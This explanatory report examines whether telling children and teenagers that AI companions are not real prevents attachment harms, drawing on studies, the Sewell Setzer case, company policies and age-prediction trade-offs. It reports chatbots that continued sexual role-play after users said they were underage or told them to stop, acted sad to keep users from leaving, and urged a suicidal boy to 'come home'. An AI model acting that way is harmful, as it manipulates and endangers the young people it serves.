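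Children who were told 14 times what the robot Nao lacked still rated their closeness to it at 3.75 out of 5 on average, and their trust in it at 3.89. *The next best friend* (2021), a doctoral thesis that brings together several of the robot studies, concludes that telling children the truth can change their relationship with a robot to some extent without preventing one from forming.

Lowering a child's trust in a companion may do more good than lowering her sense of closeness to it. One of the statements used to measure trust in the 2020 study was that Nao could keep the child's secrets. A child is right to doubt this of an AI companion, because the company holds the record of the chats. If a reminder made her hesitate before typing in her address or sending a photograph, it would do some good even if she liked the companion as much as ever.

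A useful trial would spend months following teenagers who already have AI companions, and would measure their sleep, their time with friends and how upset they felt just after a notice appeared. It would need enough isolated teenagers to analyse separately, since they are the ones critics worry about. It should also give some participants a notice that only suggests taking a break. Any notice interrupts the conversation, so without that comparison the researchers couldn't tell whether a teenager went to bed because she was reminded that her companion was a machine or because the interruption made her notice the time.

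## Which harms depend on believing the companion is real

Correcting a child's beliefs about a companion can prevent a harm only if the harm depends on a mistaken belief. If a user with all three parts of awareness could still suffer the harm, awareness isn't enough to prevent it.

| Harm | Does it need a false belief? |
|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | Yes, but not necessarily the belief that the companion is a person |
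| Guilt and obligation | They seem to, but some users who say they know better feel them anyway |
| Dependence | No |
| Lost sleep and friendships | No |
| Grief when the companion changes | No, because the change is real |
| Sexualised role-play | No |
| Encouragement of self-harm | No |

Believing the companion is real can still make any of these harms worse. For example, a girl who thinks her companion will cry when she logs off has one more reason to stay up late.

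### The Reddit study

The most detailed evidence on users who know the companion isn't real comes from a study by Namvarpour and colleagues, published in September 2026. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords to pick out 9,884 that might concern young people's reliance on AI chatbots. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify which of these were probably written by 13-to-17-year-olds and to extract quotations, keeping only those that matched the original post word for word. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 people. Software grouped similar quotations into topics, and two researchers sorted 53 of the topics into seven themes.

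The posts support the conclusion that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress, but they can't show how common these feelings are or how much that knowledge reduces them.

Nobody checked the users' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The users also chose to write publicly about their companions, which people without complaints are less likely to do.

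The search favoured posts about problems. Posts scored extra points if they combined attachment with distress or overuse with recovery, and the researchers told the model to look especially for dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping. Teenagers who enjoyed a short role-play and stopped without difficulty would rarely have been included. Of the 3,930 posts, 1,730 mentioned moral, social or academic problems, but that doesn't mean that 44% of teenage users have such problems.

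The study also doesn't compare users who know the companion is pretend with users who don't. The posts suggest that awareness isn't enough to protect a user, but they don't show how much it reduces the risk, if at all. Similarly, finding seat belt wearers among people injured in car crashes would show that seat belts don't prevent every injury, but not that they are useless.

The accounts that follow are the researchers' paraphrases, which they used so that nobody could find the posters by searching for their words.

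### Trust and guilt

Misplaced trust always involves a mistake, but not necessarily about whether the companion is a person. A boy who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice has overestimated how much it knows. A girl who tells it a secret may have forgotten that a company stores the conversation. One user in the Namvarpour collection thought they had only hidden a chat, then found that most of their older chats were missing. Another realised that ChatGPT might keep some of their data even with the history turned off. Telling these users that a chatbot has no feelings wouldn't have helped, because they were unsure about what the company does with their data.

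Guilt is harder to classify. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real. Another said a character acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while.

The guilt felt by the user with the crush may have been an automatic response that knowledge didn't stop, like the fear visitors felt on the glass walkway. But "not real" could also mean only that the chatbot wasn't human. In that case, the user might still have half believed that it could be hurt, and a better explanation might have eased the guilt. A single paraphrased sentence can't show which interpretation is right, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that guilt persists despite full awareness.

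### Dependence, sleep and friendships

People can depend on a companion they know is pretend, because talking to it makes them feel better. One Reddit user described using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had exams coming up and kept choosing the chatbot over revision. Both could describe what they were losing. A third had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable.

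Another user said that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. The comparison is partly accurate, because the chatbot does reply at once and requires nothing in return. Friends will still be slower to reply, even if the user understands why the chatbot can do this.

A few users became confused about their own memories. One user sometimes remembered an event but couldn't tell whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Someone could make this mistake even if they knew what a chatbot is.

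An experiment with people who mostly used AI for work suggests that AI can displace human contact even when nobody treats it as a companion. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They explained that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

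The loneliness result isn't especially secure, since a difference that large would turn up about 3% of the time if giving up AI had no effect. Giving up a companion could also affect a teenager very differently than giving up a work tool would. But if the finding is right, using a chatbot for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet can leave a person with less company, even without a bond or a false belief.

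It is less clear whether chatbots replace conversations that teenagers would otherwise have had. In a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 by the research institute RAND, 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody about it, according to *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* (Horváth, 2026). Without a chatbot, some of them might have talked to a parent, while others might have kept quiet. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a study of English adolescents, nearly 3% of whom had used a chatbot for mental health support. The study found that AI added to other kinds of help without replacing them. A chatbot can also lead to human contact. One Reddit user practised romantic conversations with an AI and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt.

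### Grief when a companion changes

Users can grieve over a changed companion because they correctly believe that the familiar character is gone. After a model update altered a character's personality, one Reddit user said that for them the character was dead. Another user, who knew that a software update had caused the change, compared the update to an unwanted breakup.

Many attached users understand the technology rather well. Some copied their old conversations into another account to carry on with the same characters. One said they could recreate a character on another service, but it wouldn't feel like the same companion. Another clearly knew that the companion was software, because they used an AI coding tool to build their own version of a platform when they couldn't bear to wait for access to return.

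Users who understand that the company controls a companion might rely less on that one character and be less hurt if it disappears. They might also dread losing it. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and was right that the company could take the companion away. False beliefs could still add to the grief, for example if a child thought the old character had suffered when it disappeared.

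Companies can sometimes reverse the loss. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Users objected, including some who had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

### Sexual role-play

Several Reddit users described chatbots that turned sexual without being asked. One user set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Another told a chatbot that they were underage after it began flirting, but it continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact with the user's character. A third told the chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue. Some users resorted to editing the chatbot's messages.

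These users knew what they were talking to. Those who edited the character's words were treating it as text, since you can't edit a real person's words. But they had still read material they had tried to avoid. Namvarpour and colleagues also worry that a chatbot that ignores a refusal could teach teenagers that consent is negotiable. That is plausible, but Reddit posts can't show whether it happens.

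Knowing that the companion is pretend may remove some of the fear. A girl who knows she is talking to software doesn't have to wonder whether an adult will turn up at her school. A younger child who thinks an older boyfriend is writing to her could be frightened or feel obliged to do as he says. But the sexual content would be unsuitable for a twelve-year-old whatever she believed.

### Sewell Setzer

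In the best-known case of a death after heavy companion use, the boy knew, by one account, that the companion was artificial. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. He called it Dany.

Kevin Roose reported in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (New York Times, October 2024) that Sewell knew Dany wasn't a real person and that a language model produced the replies. A message above every chat also reminded him that "everything Characters say is made up!" He became attached to Dany anyway. His grades fell, he lost interest in Formula 1 racing and in playing *Fortnite* with his friends, and he spent hours alone in his room with the chatbot. His parents sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but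 after five sessions he preferred to talk to Dany about his problems.

His mother, Megan Garcia, gave a different account of what he understood. That same month, she sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. In her complaint, she says Sewell, like many children his age, "did not have the maturity or mental capacity to understand" that the chatbot wasn't real. She also accuses the company of programming the chatbot to pass itself off as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover.

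Both accounts could be partly right. Sewell wrote in his journal that he liked staying in his room because he could detach from "this 'reality'" and feel more in love with Dany. He might have known that Dany was a program but been less sure of it while chatting.

When Sewell told the chatbot he was thinking about killing himself, it replied in character that it wouldn't let him hurt himself and would die if it lost him. In their last conversation, he told it he would come home to it, and it urged him to. A person who knew what he had said before might have recognised the danger. The chatbot's failure to recognise it didn't depend on whether Sewell believed it was real, though his beliefs may have affected how he took its words.

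Character.AI said it was heartbroken by his death and was adding protections for younger users, including a notice pointing users to a suicide prevention line, a reminder about time spent on the app and a clearer warning that the chatbot is not a real person. In court, it argued that the American constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to go ahead and said she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish.

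Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and he had other difficulties at the time. If Roose is right, the case still shows that a boy can see a permanent disclaimer, understand it and become intensely attached anyway. Nobody can tell from the case whether Sewell would have been better or worse off without the disclaimer.

### Loneliness and distress

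Large surveys find that young people who turn to chatbots for company or comfort are doing worse than those who don't. The Gallup survey found that they were lonelier, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that lonely people may turn to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or "other circumstances" may explain the link. For example, the survey found that young people with friends they knew only online were more likely to use AI for companionship.

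In Век's survey, *Исследование* (2026), 42% of young people with very high "digital attachment" reported marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low attachment. That measure covers digital technology in general, so the figures don't describe what happens to people with AI companions.

In the largest study of schoolchildren, Kamilla Bonnesen, Tracy Vaillancourt and colleagues analysed questionnaires that 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario, Canada, filled in between May 2025 and March 2026. Of these pupils, 8,408 (21%) had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships, according to uOttawa, the website of Bonnesen and Vaillancourt's university. Horváth reports that 57.7% of the pupils who had done so had emotional difficulties above a clinical threshold, compared with 29.2% of the others. Crossing the threshold suggests that a child may well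 have an anxiety or depressive disorder, but it isn't a diagnosis.

The gap shrank when the researchers accounted for loneliness and other differences between the pupils, but it didn't disappear. They suspect that children who are already struggling turn to chatbots. Vaillancourt told CBC in *As more teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) that the findings don't imply that AI causes mental health problems.

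She has good reasons to be cautious. Each pupil answered only once, so the study can't show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first. A third factor, such as bullying or a divorce, could lead a child both to feel worse and to look for somewhere private to talk. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* also reports that pupils in the study who used AI more for practical purposes had more emotional problems. Homework help doesn't involve much of a bond, so something other than a bond probably explains at least part of the link between AI use and distress.

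Most of the distressed pupils hadn't confided in a chatbot. The percentages imply that about 4,850 of the emotional users and 9,150 of the other pupils were above the threshold. Even if every emotional user had stopped confiding in chatbots and recovered completely, about two-thirds of the distressed pupils would still have been above the threshold.

These comparisons also can't show whether the pupils who understood chatbots best were any happier, because they group pupils by what they did with a chatbot rather than by what they thought it was.

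Surveying the same people several times gives better evidence of what causes what than surveying them once. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety later about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Students with good support from real people got more of the benefit and less of the risk. Something the researchers didn't measure could still explain these links. The students were also older than most of the young people parents worry about.

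If chatbots both comfort people and make them more nervous around others, a survey that measures only overall loneliness could show very little effect even though individual users were changing a great deal.

### What trials have found

Trials can test whether talking to a chatbot causes an effect, because researchers decide who talks to one. They have mostly found small effects or none, and the ones below weren't designed to study children.

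Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, describes research at the University of British Columbia in which talking to other students reduced students' loneliness by about 9%, while talking to a chatbot reduced it by about 2%. On those figures, a chatbot is a poor substitute for company but doesn't make people lonelier by itself. It could still harm someone who chose it over available company.

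*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared Replika with word games and found no overall social effect. Its participants were between 18 and 72 years old, with an average age of 34, and 155 of the 183 who started finished. They had to chat for only ten minutes a day, much less than the hours that worry parents, and most 34-year-olds have established friendships and habits.

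In the trial, participants who saw Replika as human tended to report a bigger effect on their social lives. In the researchers' analysis, this perception accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting such an effect. These results could be read as evidence that believing in the companion makes it dangerous.

But most of the details count against that conclusion. The more human Replika seemed to people, the more helpful they said it had been to their relationships. The correlation was strong, rising from 0.61 after one week to 0.71 after three. There was no link between how human Replika seemed and a separate measure of social health, which covered things like friendships and belonging. Perhaps Replika did help the people who saw it as human, or perhaps people who like a chatbot tend to rate it highly on everything.

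The word games give a reason to suspect the second explanation. Some participants attributed human qualities to the games too, and those who did reported a bigger social effect from them. In the mediation analysis, this link was about as strong for the games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). People are unlikely to have formed relationships with word games, so part of the link may only reflect how they fill in questionnaires. However, wanting company predicted seeing human qualities in Replika but not in the games.

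The researchers also measured how human Replika seemed to people, but they couldn't assign people to see it as more or less human, so the trial can't show whether falsely believing the companion is real causes harm.

Two other predictions failed. Participants who were lonelier at the start didn't see Replika as more human, although those who said they wanted someone to talk to did see it as more human. People with more mental health problems, lower self-esteem and similar difficulties didn't report larger social effects than the rest. That comparison included only 31 vulnerable people and 47 others, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

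Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the games group. People paid to try a companion may be much less likely to become habitual users than people who seek one out.

The researchers summarise two other trials. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked for longer were slightly lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so, as in the surveys, it is unclear which caused which. Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to use chatbots in a social and emotional way for five weeks, while 60 others carried on as normal. The chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent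 on it.

That last result suggests that users can become attached to a companion without becoming dependent on it, at least for a few weeks, so fondness alone does not show that a user has been harmed.

### How much harm correct beliefs could prevent

Nobody knows what proportion of young users are harmed by a companion, or how the risk differs between those who know it is pretend and those who don't. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots and well-being, describes dependence and lost human contact as documented in some groups of users, but says that nobody has yet measured these effects across a whole population. An example with invented numbers can still show what would follow if most users already know the companion is pretend.

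Suppose 1,000 teenagers have AI companions. Fifty believe the companion has human feelings for them, and 950 know that it doesn't. Over a year, 20% of the believers and 8% of the others come to harm.

- **Believers:** 50 × 20% = 10 harmed
- **Those who know:** 950 × 8% = 76 harmed

Suppose a lesson corrects all 50 false beliefs and the believers' risk falls to 8%. Four of them then come to harm instead of ten, so the lesson prevents 6 of the 86 cases, or 7%.

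In this example, awareness cuts the risk of harm by more than half compared with believing the companion is real. But 76 of the 86 harmed teenagers knew all along that the companion was pretend. A researcher who read their Reddit posts would find many who suffered despite knowing this, and might wrongly conclude that awareness doesn't protect teenagers at all.

The share of cases that a perfect lesson prevents depends on how many users are mistaken (*b*, as a fraction of all users), the risk for those who are mistaken (*r₁*) and the risk for those who aren't (*r₀*):

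**share prevented = b(r₁ − r₀) ÷ [b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀]**

Changing the numbers can change the answer completely.

| 1,000 users | Risk if mistaken | Risk if not | Harmed | Prevented by a perfect lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mistaken | 20% | 8% | 86 | 6 (7%) |
| 50 mistaken, and belief makes no difference | 8% | 8% | 80 | 0 |
| 50 mistaken, and the harm mostly needs the belief | 20% | 2% | 29 | 9 (31%) |
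| 50 mistaken, and the harm always needs the belief | 20% | 0% | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| 500 mistaken | 20% | 8% | 140 | 60 (43%) |
| 700 mistaken | 20% | 8% | 164 | 84 (51%) |

The last row might describe preschoolers. Many of the five- and six-year-olds who met Fluffo, the cartoon panda, said that it had feelings. If they meant it, most users of that age could be mistaken. Correcting them would then prevent about half the harm, with the same risks as in the first row. But the youngest children may also be the hardest to correct.

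The row with 500 mistaken users could describe teenagers if the belief is about the company that runs the companion. Nearly all of them may know that a companion is a machine, while half may be wrong about who can read their chats. A lesson about the company could therefore do far more than one about feelings to prevent harms that come from misplaced trust, such as sending a photograph that they later regret.

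The calculation assumes that the false belief itself raises the risk. If the 50 believers come to harm more often because they are lonelier, correcting their belief will leave them just as lonely, and the lesson will prevent fewer than six cases, possibly none.

The lesson could also affect the other 950. A reminder on the screen goes to everybody, including users who already know what they are talking to. If it upset some of them and raised their risk from 8% to 9%, it would cause nine or ten new cases, more than the six it had prevented. If it prompted some of them to log off and lowered their risk to 7%, it would prevent nine or ten more. Either way, the number of cases would change more among the teenagers who already knew than among those who didn't.

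## How a model should behave with users of different ages

A company that wants to protect young users from attachment harm can tell them what the companion is, change how it behaves, or keep them away from it. Telling them helps only if a false belief contributes to the harm. Changing the companion can also help users who already know it is pretend, since a character that never pleads with them to stay gives them less reason to feel guilty about leaving. Keeping young users away prevents all attachment harm if they do stay away, but they also lose any benefit they got from the companion.

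### What companies do now

OpenAI relies mostly on changing how the companion behaves. It intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, and in August 2026 it launched a separate version for those under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says this version should avoid romantic language, shouldn't lead anyone to depend on it emotionally, and shouldn't suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. The company also forbids terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, quotes Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, as saying that the company looked for cues that "might make a teenager kind of develop a relationship to it".

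OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes earlier rules that required extra care with romantic role-play and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The August rules also apply to ordinary conversation, where a teenager might read "I missed you" without having started any role-play.

During long sessions, the teen version also reminds users that they are talking to an AI and prompts them more often to take a break. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable. Banning the chatbot from implying that it has feelings looks the most promising of these measures, because it should stop the chatbot from contradicting its reminders that it is an AI.

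Outsiders can't easily tell whether ChatGPT follows the rule. OpenAI has begun publishing tests of how its models treat under-18s, but the areas it names are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. A model could do well on all of these tests and still tell teenagers that it missed them. The safety policies OpenAI offers outside developers have a similar gap. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists six, including one on romantic or violent role-play but none on emotional dependence.

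#### Character.AI

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Eleven months later the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which in the US lets a business keep operating under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and says the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. Several families had sued the company, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

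On 2 December 2026 the company announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million and would keep the platform running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The sale still needs approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI originally planned to sell the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the proposed terms put no meaningful limits on what a buyer could do with the chats. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or data.

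The accounts of under-18s will stay with the bankrupt company, which protects their secrets but may mean they lose their characters. Adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company may count a fifteen-year-old who signed up with a false birth date as an adult and hand her chats to the buyer. She could have known all along that her companion was a machine and still not have imagined that a court might have to decide who could own her conversations with it.

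#### Other companies

In 2025, Meta announced limits on how its chatbots behave with minors and which chatbots minors can use. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the company said it would train its chatbots to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and block minors from chatbots that other users had designed for sexual role-play. It also deleted passages from an internal document that had permitted romantic interactions with children. Meta called the measures temporary and promised further controls.

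Anthropic requires users of Claude, its chatbot, to be at least 18. Google has been widening access to its chatbot, Gemini, in schools. Axios reports that in August 2026 Google turned on Gemini within Google Classroom for American schools, which teach children from about age 5 to 18.

| | Main measure for minors | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A teen version without romance or implied feelings | Mostly changes the companion |
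| Character.AI | No open-ended chats with characters | Removes access |
| Meta (2025) | No sexual flirtation, and no sexual role-play chatbots made by users | Changes the companion and removes some access |
| Anthropic | Minimum age of 18 | Removes access |

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan American bill, would ban minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages.

None of these rules was written for nine-year-olds, although more than half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot. OpenAI's age-prediction system sorts accounts into under 18 and 18 or over, so a ten-year-old who gets past the minimum age will, at best, use a chatbot designed for a fifteen-year-old.

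### What researchers have proposed

In their review, Jayathilake and Ma name design for each stage of development as one of three priorities for the field. They draw on a framework that applies Piaget's stages to people's understanding of AI. At the first stage, people treat the AI as a social partner. At the next, they know what it is useful for but not how it works, and at the last they can reason about how it works. People are supposed to move to the next stage when the AI does something their current idea of it can't explain, such as making up a fact.

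If that is right, age is only a rough guide, because a fifteen-year-old who has just started using chatbots could be at an earlier stage than a ten-year-old who builds them at school. Better chatbots might also slow children's progress through the stages by making fewer mistakes for them to puzzle over. But children don't always learn much from a mistake, as with the Swedish six-year-old who decided that ChatGPT had "just lied".

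Neugnot-Cerioli's March 2026 synthesis on adolescents focuses on how a model behaves in conversation, regardless of the type of product, because a homework chatbot can become a companion in private. Companies told her they were unsure how human a chatbot should seem, how often it should remind users that it isn't a person, and whether to limit conversation length. The experts she consulted worried most about personas, unconditional approval, long sessions and intimate conversations with no particular purpose.

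Teenagers learn how to get on with people partly by being wrong about them. A boy expects his joke to be funny, nobody laughs, and he reconsiders the joke or its timing. A companion that responds as if everything he writes is hilarious never gives him that feedback. He can miss this practice even if he knows the companion is a program.

This suggests that a model should sometimes disagree with a teenager, and should tell her when a message she plans to send sounds unkind. The experts had more confidence in chatbots with a clear purpose, such as helping someone prepare for a difficult conversation. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges, though, that expert opinion can't replace evidence about what happens to teenagers.

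Other proposals deal with how a relationship ends. Under the CARE framework, designers should consider the user's needs, take account of attachment, show empathy respectfully and make it easy to leave. Namvarpour and colleagues want users to be able to control what the companion remembers and take their chat histories elsewhere. They also want companies to offer emotional as well as technical help to people who are leaving. These proposals fit the Reddit accounts better than the rest of the design literature does, since so many of those users understood what they were talking to but struggled to stop.

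### What the evidence supports at each age

The recommendations in the table are inferences from studies of what children believe, from the robot experiments and from young users' own accounts. Nobody has compared children whose companions follow these rules with children whose companions don't.

| | When to say what it is | Whether to play characters | How to show warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool (3–6) | At the start and whenever the child asks, with an adult there to help | In short stories, with an adult there | Praise what the child made or did |
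| Middle childhood (7–11) | The same, with an explanation of how it remembers things | In stories and games, but not as a best friend | The same, and take an interest in the child's plans |
| Adolescence (12–17) | At the start, when asked and when the user seems unsure, including who keeps the chats | Yes, but not as a romantic partner | Be friendly without claiming to need the user |

For preschoolers, there is a stronger case for having an adult present than for any particular wording. Many five- and six-year-olds said that Fluffo the panda had feelings, and nobody has shown that an explanation corrects this belief in children so young. A parent can see that a child looks worried and explain again at bedtime. There is also no good evidence that preschoolers gain anything from an open-ended companion that they wouldn't get from a toy, so a company would lose little by not offering them a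 companion.

Children of eight and nine can understand an explanation, as the Dutch children who met the robot Nao did. The model should also explain its memory to them, because they can mistake a stored detail for a sign of affection. It can play a pirate or a talking shark, especially a character the child has written, because the child then does some of the imagining. A ready-made best friend who asks about the child's day every night leaves the child much less to imagine.

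Most teenagers know that a chatbot is a machine, so reminding them adds little. They seem less sure about who can read their chats and who can change the character, and a model could usefully bring this up when a user is about to send a photograph or confide something about another person. The model can still play characters. A teenager directing a troupe of travelling actors in a role-play gets a lot from it, and most plots fail if the villain can never be cruel.

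Romance is harder to judge. Many teenagers are curious about it and some find the practice useful, but the Reddit posts show how easily a character can turn sexual against the user's wishes. A model could keep much of the benefit by helping a user plan what to say to a crush, without pretending to be in love with the user.

A companion shouldn't act sad when a user of any age wants to leave, because even someone who knows the companion is pretend may feel guilty. A user who hears "Goodnight, good luck with the test" instead loses nothing of value. The companion can still express sadness in fiction, for example by playing a pirate who weeps when his ship sinks, as long as the character isn't sad about the user leaving.

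### What a model can truthfully say about its feelings

A model that is asked about its feelings has to answer a question on which AI companies disagree. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether they matter morally for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Telling a child that the model has no feelings treats Suleyman's view as settled, but a ten-year-old who is told that it might have feelings is likely to conclude that it does.

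Children mostly ask narrower questions than whether a model can experience anything, such as whether it missed them. To miss someone, you have to mind their absence while they are away. A chatbot normally generates text when it receives a message and does nothing in that conversation until the next one arrives. Even if a model might experience something while it replies, there is no reason to think it spends the weekend waiting for a child to come back. Some apps do message first, but that is because a company set them up to do so.

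A model can say that it doesn't miss the user without settling whether AIs could be conscious, because nothing supports the claim "I missed you" on either view. The notice that New York requires is also consistent with both views, since it states only that a companion can't feel *human* emotion, though few ten-year-olds will notice the word "human".

A model should give a reason for what it tells a child about its feelings. Companies can train a model to claim feelings or to deny them, so its answer alone is poor evidence either way, and a child who uses two apps may get two different answers. A reason such as "I'm not doing anything between our chats" is a claim about how the software works, which a parent can look up.

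A strict ban on implying feelings would also rule out phrases like "I'm glad you told me" and "I'm sorry to hear that". Teenagers presumably read these as good manners, as adults do when a bank uses them. It seems safer to avoid them with a six-year-old. A model can usually be just as kind by talking about the child's experience, for example by saying "That sounds like a horrible lunchtime." It is not known whether young users would find this as comforting, because the study that compared a warm chatbot with a transparent one also made the transparent one dry.

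### "Do you miss me when I'm gone?"

The truthful answer to this question is the same at every age, but a six-year-old, a ten-year-old and a fifteen-year-old need different explanations. Nobody has tested the replies below on children.

The model could tell a six-year-old, "I'm a computer program, so I don't miss anybody. I don't get lonely when you go. You can stop whenever you like, and nothing bad will happen." The reply is short and describes what the program lacks, which had more effect in the robot experiments than explaining how the machine worked. It uses "anybody" because "I don't miss you" could sound as if the companion missed other children. The last sentence addresses the worry that may have prompted the question. If the model has been playing a panda, it should step out of character to answer, because it can't tell whether the child is asking as part of the game or about the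 real world.

A model could tell a ten-year-old, "I'm a program, and I'm not doing anything between our chats. I asked about your swimming lesson because the app saved what you told me, not because I'd been thinking about you. The company that runs the app keeps that information, so leave out things like your address." This covers all three parts of awareness. The model shouldn't tell her to keep all her secrets to herself, though, because a child who is being hurt at home might follow that advice and tell no one.

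If a fifteen-year-old asks whether the model misses her when she's gone, it could reply, "No. Nothing happens here between your messages, so I don't notice that you've gone. People disagree about whether an AI could have feelings, but you don't owe me your time. Did something make you wonder?" She can cope with the uncertainty about feelings, and she probably already knew that the model doesn't notice her absence. She may be joking, testing the chatbot or hoping for a yes, and the question at the end gives her a chance to explain.

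When a user asks whether the model will miss her when she is "gone", the model should answer carefully at any age, and especially if she is a teenager who has sounded hopeless. She may be asking whether anyone would miss her if she died, and an immediate, honest "no" would then be a terrible reply. Before explaining what chatbots do between messages, the model should ask what she means and, if the conversation points that way, ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide. OpenAI tells its models to urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

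### When the age estimate is wrong

To give these different replies, a model needs some idea of how old the user is. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT estimates this from the user's stated age, how old the account is, when the user is usually active and how they use ChatGPT. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for minors.

ChatGPT's age-detection system makes mistakes in both directions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. OpenAI may have improved the system since then. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teen version.

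Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, about the proportion among Character.AI's American accounts. The first row of the table uses the 12% figure, and the other error rates are invented.

| | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults as a share of teen-version users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 12% of minors, misjudges 5% of adults | 12 | 45 | 34% |
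| Misses 4% of minors, misjudges 15% of adults | 4 | 135 | 58% |

The more cautious setting protects eight more minors but puts 90 more adults in the wrong version. Which setting is better depends on how much the two versions differ. Treating a minor as an adult is a serious error if the adult version offers erotic role-play, as OpenAI was planning when the 12% figure came out, but neither error matters much if the versions differ only in how they discuss wine.

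### What checking costs

Adults wrongly classified as minors in ChatGPT can correct the error by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. OpenAI has said that asking adults for identity documents compromises their privacy but is worth it. Biometric Update criticizes OpenAI for describing the selfie check as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition.

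Users can stay in the teen version without submitting a selfie, so most of this burden falls on adults mistaken for minors. A legal ban on companions for minors would affect many more people, since every adult who wanted a companion would have to prove their age. Estimating age from behaviour also intrudes on privacy, because a system has to examine when people chat and what they chat about. Character.AI's chats were put up for auction, so users have some reason to be wary of promises about such data.

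### Losing the companion

Teenagers who were coping well lose something when access is removed, and those who weren't may lose more. Neugnot-Cerioli thinks supportive tools could most help socially anxious and isolated teenagers and those with no adult they trust. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers without a safe chatbot will "go to a less safe model experience". Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, has argued that companions are unsafe for children because companies design them to create attachment and dependency.

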